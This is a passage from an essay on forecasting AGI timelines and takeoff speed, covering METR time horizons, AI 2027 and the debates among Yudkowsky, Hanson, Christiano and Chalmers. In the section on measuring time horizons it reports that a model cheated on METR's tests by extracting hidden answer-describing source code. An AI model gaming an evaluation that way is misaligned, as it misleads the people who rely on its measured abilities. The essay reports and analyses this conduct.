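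Short-range forecasts give better evidence because their outcomes are already known, and most of their errors underestimate progress. In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, paid professional forecasters to predict AI scores on a set of competition mathematics problems. They expected the best system to solve about 13% by June 2022, but it solved 50%. They also slightly overestimated progress in making image classifiers hard to fool.

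The Forecasting Research Institute held a larger tournament in 2022, with 169 participants, roughly half of them superforecasters. It lasted four months and, according to Hadshar, rewarded participants for persuasive reasoning as well as accurate predictions. They still badly underestimated AI. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025).

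The 2026 panel may have made the same mistake. Its members predicted the length of the longest software tasks that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year, as measured by METR. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. By early May, before the survey closed, METR had published a result of 3.1 hours, which was most of the increase the experts expected for the whole year.

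Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with eighteen months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic, and what they expected in six months usually took six to eighteen. If that ratio also held for longer forecasts, the powerful AI that Anthropic forecasts would arrive between early 2027 and early 2031. It may well not hold, because forecasting the next product is much easier than forecasting AI that can do a Nobel Prize winner's work.

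The superforecasters seem to have learned from this. In 2022 they were more sceptical than the experts, but in spring 2026 they gave slightly earlier dates for AGI than the experts did. They also expected AI to handle eight-hour software tasks by 2028, two years earlier than the experts' date. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026 they raised their estimate of AI's importance on Silver's scale by about twice as much as the experts did.

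These errors are a good reason to be somewhat suspicious of the panels' later dates, but they don't show how many years to subtract. Forecasters could predict progress on tests much too late and still be roughly right about occupations. Olympiad problems have definite answers, and a computer can mark most software tasks, whereas an accountant's year of work includes missing documents, clients who change their minds, and mistakes that nobody notices until the audit.

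## Forecasts from measured AI capabilities

To compare an AI system with a worker, forecasters need test results in a unit that also applies to work. METR uses the time a task takes a skilled person. Knowing that an AI system usually completes a two-hour task is more informative about jobs than knowing that it scored 71% on an exam. METR calls its measure the time horizon, and Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, says METR's graph of time horizons may be the most-watched in AI (Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*).

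### How METR measures a time horizon

METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as quickly as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It then runs an AI model six times on each task, usually with the same instructions. A computer can check the answers.

Models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, so METR fits an S-shaped curve to each model's results to estimate its chance of success at each task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. For example, a model that completes 90% of ten-minute tasks, half of all two-hour tasks and 10% of 24-hour tasks has a time horizon of two hours. A person would need two hours for such a task, but the model typically finishes several times faster.

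| Model | Date | 50% time horizon | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 3 to 12 hours |
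| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | At least 16 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure |

The values up to Opus 4.5 come from Time Horizon 1.1, the version of the test that METR (2026) released in January. METR corrected a statistical mistake in March, so its current values differ slightly from these.

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The January figures put the doubling time at 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023, and 89 days since 2024. Progress seems to have sped up, but the choice of tasks also affects the estimate. When METR enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although both estimates used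 mostly the same models.

The most recent values are the least reliable. The January collection has 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest. METR also needs tasks that a model can't do to find the model's limit. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so the upper end of the range for Opus 4.6 is 66 hours. METR's David Rein wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it" (quoted in Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). Only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, and METR now warns that measurements above that length are unreliable.

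Cheating makes time horizons even harder to measure. In June METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Estimates of its time horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the cheating, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. If time horizons double every four months, that range covers about a year and a half of progress. METR did not consider any of the figures reliable.

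### From twelve hours to a working year

A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 167 times the twelve-hour horizon of Opus 4.6, so reaching it would take about 7.4 doublings. If the horizon doubles every four months, roughly the pace since 2024, it reaches a working year in mid-2028. At the older pace of seven months, it does so in mid-2030.

Uncertainty about the starting point affects the forecast almost as much. At the four-month pace, the forecast date is the end of 2028 if the true horizon of Opus 4.6 was 5 hours, and autumn 2027 if it was 66 hours.

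The same method gave a much later date a year earlier. In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a one-hour horizon, eleven doublings short of a working year. At seven months per doubling, models would have reached a working year in mid-2031. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argued at the time that METR's study was evidence against the most aggressive forecasts, which was fair given those numbers. The date has since moved three years earlier, one year because models have exceeded the old trend and two because the forecast now assumes a faster trend from here on.

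The table shows how the date changes with the horizon required. Every row starts from Opus 4.6 except the last, which starts from 3.1 hours, the longest 80% horizon METR had published by early May 2026.

| Horizon required | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| One working month, 50% success | Spring 2027 | Spring 2028 |
| One working year, 50% success | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
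| Three working years, 50% success | Early 2029 | Spring 2031 |
| A 40-year career, 50% success | Spring 2030 | Mid-2033 |
| One working year, 80% success | Spring 2029 | Autumn 2031 |

None of these is yet a date for AGI, because nobody knows which row, if any, corresponds to it. The second-to-last row is probably too demanding, because an accountant's 80,000-hour career is made up of many shorter tasks. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. The better measure is the length of the longest pieces of a job that nobody can usefully split up, and for many jobs that may be months rather than decades.

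### Marcus and the 50% bar

Soon after the graph appeared, Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, praised the care METR had taken over its tasks but called the premise flawed. METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a person, then rates a model by the length of task it gets right half the time. Marcus also thought METR had claimed far more in its blog and social media posts than its technical report supported.

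A 50% success rate is much too low for replacing staff, since an employer would be unlikely to keep a bookkeeper who got half the accounts wrong. METR uses 50% because it can measure time horizons most precisely at that level. To measure a 99% horizon, it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result. METR also publishes 80% horizons, which have grown at nearly the same rate as the 50% horizons.

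The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons can be large. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on the older version of the test, but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. The difference is 3.4 doublings, or about fourteen months at the recent pace. Requiring higher reliability therefore postpones the forecast by a year or two, and by more if the required reliability is very high, but it doesn't change the trend.

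Marcus's doubt about measuring a task's difficulty by how long it takes people is harder to answer. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeds every time on about a third, fails every time on another third, and has mixed results on the rest. If human time were a good measure of difficulty for a machine, tasks of similar length would have more similar results. Extra attempts can help with the mixed group, but a company still needs its engineers if the AI always fails at a third of their work.

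### Messy work

The tasks that METR can mark automatically are also unusually tidy. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points out that they involve no other people or AI agents, rarely require anyone to economise on a limited resource, and seldom carry a penalty for mistakes. He also thinks that METR timed too few people and that they were too unrepresentative. He concludes that the graph provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of office workers.

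METR accepts much of the criticism of its tasks. The people it times are new to each project, so its two-hour tasks resemble two hours of work by a new hire or a freelancer. Wiblin thinks an employee who knew the software well might need as little as a tenth of the time for some tasks. If that were true of every task, the real horizon would be a tenth of the published one, and with the horizon doubling every four months, the forecast would slip by thirteen months.

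But Witkin goes too far in calling the graph almost uninformative. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop", and two months later, after trying new ones, he compared them to a powerful alien tool. Many other programmers changed their minds that winter. Horizons on METR's tidy tasks had been rising throughout the year, so the graph gave some warning of a change that people later noticed in their own work.

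METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other activities, including self-driving and using a computer. METR found similar exponential trends in these activities, though the horizons were very different. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by factors of hundreds or thousands.

Greenblatt found an even larger contrast within programming. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he estimated that by March 2026 the 50% horizon on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas was between a month and several years. He had given AI systems two such projects, and they completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. An AI can write its own tests for such a project and keep fixing whatever fails, so a bad decision does little lasting harm.

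If Greenblatt is right, AI may already have reached a one-year horizon on some tasks, but it hasn't replaced most office workers. He thinks the horizon at 90% reliability is far shorter. His systems also had poor judgement about which ideas to pursue, and he says this judgement is improving substantially more slowly than their general ability to work alone. He nearly doubled his estimate of the chance that AI will fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028, but only to a little under 30%.

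A METR update in November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Gains on tasks with checkable answers were still exponential, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*. Models did worse on tasks that needed judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These few tasks don't establish a trend, but designing a good test is a normal part of AI research, so the failure is relevant to forecasts that AI will soon do that research alone.

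On the day of that update, the technology writer Ramez Naam compared the forecasts with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times longer than those inside OpenAI and 41 times longer than those inside Google (Naam, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*). Greenblatt had earlier estimated a 2- or 3-fold difference between METR's tasks and typical tasks inside AI companies. The estimates may differ partly because Naam compares company data with projections for recent models rather than METR's measurements of them, and partly because he uses a stricter success rate.

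A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which would take about twenty months at the recent pace. That delay applies only if horizons grow as fast on real work as on benchmarks. Naam says they don't, and that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts imply. If he is right, the gap between benchmarks and messy work widens over time, and adding a fixed number of months to the forecast won't correct it. Wiblin lists the difference between clean and messy work as one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI.

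### AI 2027 and the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, uses time horizons in a more elaborate way. It became known for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. Its later AI Futures Model starts from a milestone called the automated coder. A company has one when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

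Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, explain how they use time horizons to forecast when the automated coder will arrive. The forecaster chooses the horizon that an automated coder would need, then uses METR's trend to estimate how much "effective compute" an AI company must have to reach it. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for better algorithms, so halving the computation needed for a given result doubles effective compute. The model then estimates when a leading company will have enough, and projects the takeoff that might follow.

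*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder moved from late 2029 at the start of 2026 to mid-2028 by April. He had shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, which takes a month and a half off each future doubling. Opus 4.6 had also impressed him so much that he lowered the 80% horizon required from three years to one, which brings the date forward by about six months.

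His mid-2028 date is earlier than the spring 2029 that simple extrapolation gives for a one-year horizon at 80%. The model can reach that horizon sooner if each doubling is easier than the one before. Greenblatt says this might happen because, once an AI notices and fixes its own mistakes reliably enough, long tasks are hardly harder for it than short ones. He sees signs of this on easily checked tasks. However, METR found that a steady exponential fitted its data from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a curve of ever-faster growth.

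AI Futures acknowledges the weaknesses of this method. It doesn't know which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does, and small disagreements about the shape of the curve lead to very different dates. In August it added two alternatives, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other, which it prefers, based on uplift, meaning how much faster engineers work with AI.

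To forecast uplift, or how much AI speeds up engineers' work, forecasters extrapolate only the part above normal speed. If engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI as without it, and the extra 0.5 doubles every six months, they would work twice as fast after six months, three times as fast after a year and five times as fast after eighteen months. Forecasters extend this trend until uplift reaches the level expected of an automated coder. This method avoids guessing what a one-year horizon means for a company, but outsiders have trouble measuring how much AI speeds up the staff.

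*AI 2027* made enough specific predictions for its authors to grade it. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared each quantitative prediction with what had happened and found that progress had run at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. The 65% figure depends on the averaging method, since the median for individual predictions was 84%. In July they revised the overall figure to about 75% after more data came in.

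The scenario covered about 32 months, from April 2025 to the end of 2027. At 65% of that pace, the same events would take 49 months and reach superintelligence in mid-2029. At 75%, they would take 43 months and end in autumn 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo cautioned that growth in computing power and staff would probably slow, which would delay these events further unless AI's contribution to research made up for it.

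In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues concluded that AI was contributing much more to AI progress than they had thought. METR had just estimated, in a heavily redacted study, that AI progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), they calculated that this put the speed-up from AI five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. They mean a system so capable that a company would rather keep it and fire every human researcher than have the world's best human researchers and no AI.

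| Forecast published | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025, in *AI 2027* | Full automation of coding, then superintelligence | During 2027 |
| Around the start of 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% chance before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 (all the authors) |

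Kokotajlo wrote about the new date, "I am scared, sad, and angry," according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

The scenario could be running at three-quarters speed in July and be overtaken by November because the two comparisons use different quantities. The July grade averages many predictions, while the November comparison looks only at how much AI speeds up AI progress, and relies on one study of one company. METR itself would not be surprised if the true overall rate were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one.

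Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, agrees with the direction of the change but not its size. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%. He also complains that people who changed their forecasts because of METR's study should have done so months earlier, based on what Anthropic and OpenAI had already said about their own progress.

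### The Epoch Capabilities Index

METR's graph covers a narrow range of work. The Epoch Capabilities Index is broader and combines about 40 benchmarks from many fields into one score for each model. Epoch AI estimates the difficulty of the benchmarks and the ability of the models together, so a model can get a score without being tested on every benchmark. A high score on a hard benchmark raises a model's index more than the same score on an easy one.

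Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives GPT-4 about 126 points in March 2023 and GPT-5 150 in August 2025, an average gain of ten points a year. GPT-6 Astra reached 167 in September 2026, a gain of about sixteen points a year since GPT-5. Wiblin dates the faster growth to the first reasoning models, in September 2024, and says progress has since been two to three times as fast. Epoch AI's estimate is somewhat lower, at about 90% faster since April 2024.

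The index therefore supports METR's finding that progress has sped up, using tests from well beyond programming. It doesn't settle the problem of messy work, because most benchmarks also have answers that are easy to mark. It also can't produce a date for AGI by itself. A score of 167 indicates more capability than a score of 150, but no score corresponds to the ability of a competent lawyer or to a year of work. Forecasters have to convert the scores into another measure first, and some use them to estimate the time horizons of models that METR hasn't measured.

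### Kurzweil's exponential and METR's

Kurzweil and the forecasters who use METR's graph both extend an exponential trend, but Kurzweil tracks how much computation a dollar of hardware provides, while METR tracks what AI systems can do. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* compares the METR graph with Moore's law. The two have much the same role as public symbols of rapid progress, but almost opposite strengths as evidence about when human-level AI will arrive.

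Kurzweil's record of computing prices goes back more than a century, and anyone can check how many calculations a chip performs, but it is difficult to infer intelligence from hardware. METR avoids that step by testing whether AI systems can finish programming tasks, which depends on both hardware and software. However, its trend starts in 2019, its tasks are much narrower than human work, and after only seven years it had trouble measuring the best models. A forecast of AGI based on either trend can therefore be wrong even if the trend continues as predicted.

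METR's trend is also much steeper than Kurzweil's. Underestimating the brain's computing power a thousandfold delays Kurzweil's hardware date by thirteen years, whereas the same error in the required time horizon delays a forecast by only three years and four months at the recent pace. METR's forecasts are therefore much more sensitive to whether the pace continues than to a bad guess about the required horizon. Luu's complaint that Kurzweil extended a curve without asking what produced it applies here too. Companies have doubled the time horizon repeatedly partly by rapidly increasing their spending on computing power, which they can't do forever.

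Kurzweil has kept his 2029 forecast since 1999, whereas Kokotajlo moved his dates by more than a year between January and November. Revising a forecast when the evidence changes is good practice, but anyone who planned around Kokotajlo's January median would have needed a new plan by April.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues more generally in his essay *Broad timelines* that the evidence isn't good enough to show precisely when AI will transform the world, so people should spread their probabilities over a wide range of years and prepare for both early and late arrival. The calculations above give his view some support, because reasonable choices of doubling time, reliability and required horizon produce dates from 2027 to 2033, even without allowing for messy work.

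The AI Futures authors could reply that a wide range is right only while the evidence is weak, and that the November data were strong enough to narrow it. If AI has doubled the pace of progress at a leading company, giving the 2040s the same weight as before would mean ignoring new evidence. But Ord's argument doesn't require the weights to stay the same. A broad forecast can put more weight on 2027 than it did a year ago and still leave a substantial chance for the 2030s and later.

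Mowshowitz's view on planning is close to Ord's, even though his own forecast dates are early. He thinks it is a clear mistake to give superintelligence in 2027 no serious chance, but he rejects any plan that fails if it takes longer. Data like Naam's could eventually narrow the range. If AI is five doublings behind on real work, catching up would take less than two years at four months per doubling, or five years at one year per doubling.

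## Arguments about how fast the takeoff would be

A company that fully automates its AI research in 2028 might have a system far beyond human ability by the end of that year, or it might still be working towards one in 2050. Nobody has ever seen a takeoff, so forecasters rely on analogies, such as the evolution of the human brain and the history of inventions, and on reasoning about what happens when AI systems build others that are better at AI research.

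### Yudkowsky and Hanson on a local takeoff

In late 2008 Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argued with Yudkowsky about takeoff in a long series of blog posts. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts as a book. "Foom" is their word for an AI suddenly becoming much more capable. They mainly disagreed about whether one small project could get so far ahead of everybody else that it ended up in control.

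In *The Age of Em*, Hanson later described the scenario he doubts, which he calls a "local" intelligence explosion. A small team and its one AI system start with resources that are tiny on a global scale. They then find a big innovation in the AI's software architecture, and their progress takes off. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces the passage.

Yudkowsky thinks a fast takeoff could happen because an AI that improves its own design can use its greater ability to make the next improvement. Engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades, but the engineers' brains, which do the hardest part, have stayed the same. If each gain in ability leads to a large enough further gain, Yudkowsky argued, the AI could go from unimpressive to overwhelming in weeks or even hours.

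Yudkowsky's main evidence that the returns could be large is the difference between humans and chimpanzees. A human brain is three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's and built on much the same plan, and the two lineages separated only about six million years ago, which is recent in evolutionary terms. But the difference in engineering ability is much larger than the difference in brain size, since humans have been to the Moon and chimpanzees use stones to crack nuts. Brain tissue also uses a lot of energy, so if larger brains had quickly stopped being worth that energy, natural selection would have stopped favouring them. Yudkowsky concluded that fairly small changes in a mind's design can make an enormous difference to what it can do.

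Hanson asked his readers to imagine they were investors considering a company called UberTool. The company had found a set of tools useful for improving one another, and it planned to keep the improvements to itself until it could enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance of doing this.

Hanson thought the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart came closest to trying it. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. Six years later the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing, email and hypertext. Engelbart was working with what Hanson called the most powerful invention of the century, and he understood its uses long before most people did. Yet his team never became radically productive, even at improving its own tools. It lost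 most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson's explanation was that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He doubted that Engelbart would have done much better even if he could have seen a demonstration of modern software.

Hanson also expected a leading project to have trouble keeping its lead, because competitors copy what they can find out. The first form of life on Earth seems to have eliminated every rival, but many more competitors survived the transitions to farming and industry. He thought this was mainly because information had begun to leak much more easily, and he expected leaks to make the next big transition less lopsided too.

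Yudkowsky accepted nearly all of this as a list of things that affect a competitor's lead, but he added how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own work. He thought this explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse, didn't. If handling documents takes up a tenth of an inventor's day, perfect document tools would make the inventor only about 11% faster, because they don't speed up the thinking that fills the rest of the day.

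Engelbart's failure is therefore good evidence about tools that people use, but not about AI systems that replace those people. The chimpanzee comparison also has a problem, because people with brains about as large as ours have existed for roughly 300,000 years but began farming only about 12,000 years ago. The main change was in the knowledge they accumulated and passed on, which fits Hanson's thousands of small insights at least as well as it fits Yudkowsky's better design.

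### Christiano's slow takeoff

In his essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. This definition concerns how quickly AI changes the world, rather than how quickly a laboratory system improves.

The table shows two invented worlds. In both, output starts at 100 and first doubles within a single year in year 5.

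| Year | Growth, slow takeoff | Output | Growth, fast takeoff | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 110 | 3% | 103 |
| 2 | 20% | 132 | 3% | 106 |
| 3 | 20% | 158 | 3% | 109 |
| 4 | 30% | 206 | 3% | 113 |
| 5 | 100% | 412 | 100% | 225 |

"Slow" is a rather misleading word for the first scenario. For world output to double in four years, it has to grow by about 19% a year, nearly twice China's average rate during its boom. At the present rate of about 3%, doubling takes more than twenty years.

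The slow world also changes earlier. By the end of year 4 its output has doubled, while people in the other world have noticed almost nothing. Someone who agrees with Christiano should therefore expect the most powerful systems to arrive in a world that AI has already thrown into upheaval. That would give governments more warning, though perhaps not much time to use it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could drive a century of technological progress in a few years, and that decisions about new weapons of mass destruction and AI-enabled autocracy, many of them hard to reverse, would then come in quick succession.

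Christiano expects a slow takeoff mostly for economic reasons. Many people want to make money from AI, so for nearly any powerful system, somebody will already have built and sold a slightly worse one. He therefore expects AI that is mediocre at improving itself to come before AI that is great at it.

He also has an answer to the chimpanzee comparison. Evolution never selected chimpanzees for doing science or accumulating culture, so it could easily have missed a simple change that would have made them far better at both. AI companies are looking for such changes, and will probably have found most of the easy ones by the time their systems approach human level, leaving fewer opportunities for a sudden leap.

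Yudkowsky could reply by comparing AI self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction. It runs away once each improvement leads, on average, to more than one other, so a small change in the AI can make an enormous difference to the result. But even if each improvement leads to only 0.8 others on average, one improvement produces five in all, counting itself. Companies would surely notice research tools that multiplied their progress by five. Whether anyone has time to respond depends on how long AI takes to get from 0.8 to 1.1, which we can't estimate from the analogy.

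Yudkowsky and Christiano argued at length about takeoff speed in late 2021, and the history of AI didn't settle it. Before AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, the best programs still needed a head start of several stones against professional players. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. To almost everyone outside the company, this looked like the kind of jump that Yudkowsky expects. Christiano's side can answer that few people had spent much money on Go until a rich company took it up, and that inside DeepMind the program presumably improved a little at a time. Both can be right, since progress that is gradual inside a company can look sudden from outside. This is a bit worrying for anyone who hopes that gradual progress will provide warning, because a government sees only what a company chooses to show it.

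They also disagreed about whether economic output is a good indicator. Yudkowsky expects regulation and habit to keep AI out of much of the economy until very late, so he thinks output could look normal right up to the takeoff. If so, Christiano's test could still show who was right, but possibly too late to be useful.

### Jumps in past technologies

A sudden leap in AI is easier to believe if technologies often leap far ahead of their trends. AI Impacts looked for such leaps in 37 historical trends and published its main results in 2020. The researchers extended each trend from before a given invention, then calculated how many years of progress at the old rate would equal the jump that came with the invention. If a record had been rising by one unit a year and then jumped by 150 units, they would count a discontinuity of about 150 years.

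They found ten events that clearly delivered more than a century of progress at once. The largest jump came from the atomic bomb, which advanced explosive power per unit of weight by thousands of years' worth of progress. The first telegraph cable across the Atlantic cut the time needed to send a short message from days to hours. The list also includes the George Washington Bridge, whose main span was nearly twice as long as the previous record.

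About a third of the trends contained at least one jump of that size. But the researchers had chosen many of the trends because somebody suspected a jump, so a third is at best an upper limit for technologies in general. That figure also counts jumps at any point in a trend's recorded history. If a typical record ran for 150 years, the chance of a jump in any five-year period would be about 1%.

Bostrom suggested in *Superintelligence* that a single clever software insight might suddenly produce superhuman AI. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) objected in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that Bostrom had shown only that this was possible and had given no evidence that it was likely. The results from AI Impacts give Thorstad some support, as they are fairly strong evidence against assuming that one insight will be enough.

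The historical cases AI Impacts studied are much weaker evidence against an intelligence explosion than against a sudden jump. A longer bridge doesn't help anyone design the next one, so the history of bridges can't show what happens when AI helps design better AI. A takeoff could also follow a smooth curve that keeps getting steeper, which AI Impacts would not count as a discontinuity.

### Chalmers's argument and the proportionality thesis

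Good had called an intelligence explosion unquestionable. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rewrote the argument in steps so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which step was wrong:

1. People will build AI at least as intelligent as an average human, within centuries.
2. Within decades of that, there will be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
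3. Within further decades, there will be AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

Each step of Chalmers's argument assumes that nothing, such as a war, a shortage of resources, or a decision to stop, prevents people or machines from using their abilities. He thought a decision to stop was the most likely obstacle. He wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, a much later date than Kurzweil's. He thought a takeoff lasting years was not unreasonable, but his argument still works if it lasts for decades.

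The third step relies on what he called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of AI is 10% more intelligent than the last, intelligence grows a hundredfold after 49 generations. But if the first gain is 10% and each later gain is half the one before, intelligence never rises more than about 21% above its starting level.

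In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), Toby Walsh, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales, thinks something like the second pattern is more likely. He expected superhuman machines in 30 or 40 years, but thinks people might have to program much of their intelligence painfully by hand. In his experience, most AI systems improve quickly at first and then get stuck, and he sees no reason why a self-improving system should be different.

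Chalmers had already named diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind. He answered that a 10% increase in intelligence would probably lead to breakthroughs that produced a gain of more than 10% in the next generation. As an example, he wrote that a fairly small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing of importance.

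Thorstad found this argument very weak, and he's right. Turing is a single example from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so his case can't show that returns stay high through dozens of generations. Many of his contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was, yet they didn't design computers, which suggests that intelligence and the ability to design intelligent machines are different things.

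Chalmers knew that he had no proof. In 2012 he answered 26 commentaries in a second article titled *The Singularity*, and said he was mildly disappointed that none had concentrated on the proportionality thesis, since he thought his argument might depend on it. He also repeated a parody from a teacher in an audience at Berkeley. A superteacher could teach people to be even better teachers than itself, and they could do the same for their pupils, so there would unquestionably be a "teaching explosion". This reasoning fails if a pupil's brain limits what any teacher can achieve. Believers in an intelligence explosion have to show that machines face no similar limit, or at least won't reach one soon.

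### Harder problems and more researchers

Thorstad bases his case for diminishing returns on the history of research, which he compares to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, drug companies got more than forty approved drugs for every billion dollars they spent on research, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s, they got less than one. Chip makers kept Moore's law going between 1971 and 2014, but each unit of research effort became eighteen times less productive. Thorstad argues that a more capable researcher would also face diminishing returns, because the remaining discoveries are just as hard to make no matter who attempts them.

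But the chips kept improving for those 43 years because companies put far more people and money into the work. An AI company could add researchers much faster than that. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), pointed out that anyone with enough hardware can copy a digital mind, whereas a human expert takes decades to raise and train. Thorstad has shown that research gets harder, and Muehlhauser and Salamon have shown that AI could supply much more of it. The disagreement is about which happens faster, and neither argument settles that.

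Copying and speed also help answer two of Walsh's other objections. One is that speed isn't intelligence, since a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. This is true of dogs, but a takeoff is supposed to start with a system that can already do research. A physicist who thought a million times faster would finish a forty-year career in 21 minutes. Chalmers made the same point by imagining a being that achieves in one second what the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, achieved in years. He thought this being would be many levels beyond us, even if it were no cleverer than the people on the project.

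Walsh argues that getting better at a task is different from getting better at learning, and he counts this among his strongest arguments. A speech-recognition system can learn to recognise more words without improving how it learns. People also find it hard to improve their own general intelligence, and average IQ scores have risen only slowly over a century. The comparison with people is less convincing than the speech-recognition example. Muehlhauser and Salamon noted that researchers could edit a copy of a digital mind, test it, and go back to the original if the change failed, which nobody can do with a brain.

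Bottlenecks are harder to dismiss. Thorstad gives the example of an algorithm in which nine-tenths of the work can be sped up and the rest can't. Even if the nine-tenths took no time, the algorithm would run only ten times faster. AI research likewise depends on mining materials, building chip factories and supplying electricity, and more thinking can't eliminate the time that physical steps such as setting concrete take. Chalmers expected foreseeable energy supplies to be enough for many generations of AI, but this doesn't address how long the power stations would take to build.

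A bottleneck that limited AI research to ten times its current speed would prevent Vinge's singularity of days or months. But the next decade's progress would still arrive in a year, which many people would consider an intelligence explosion.

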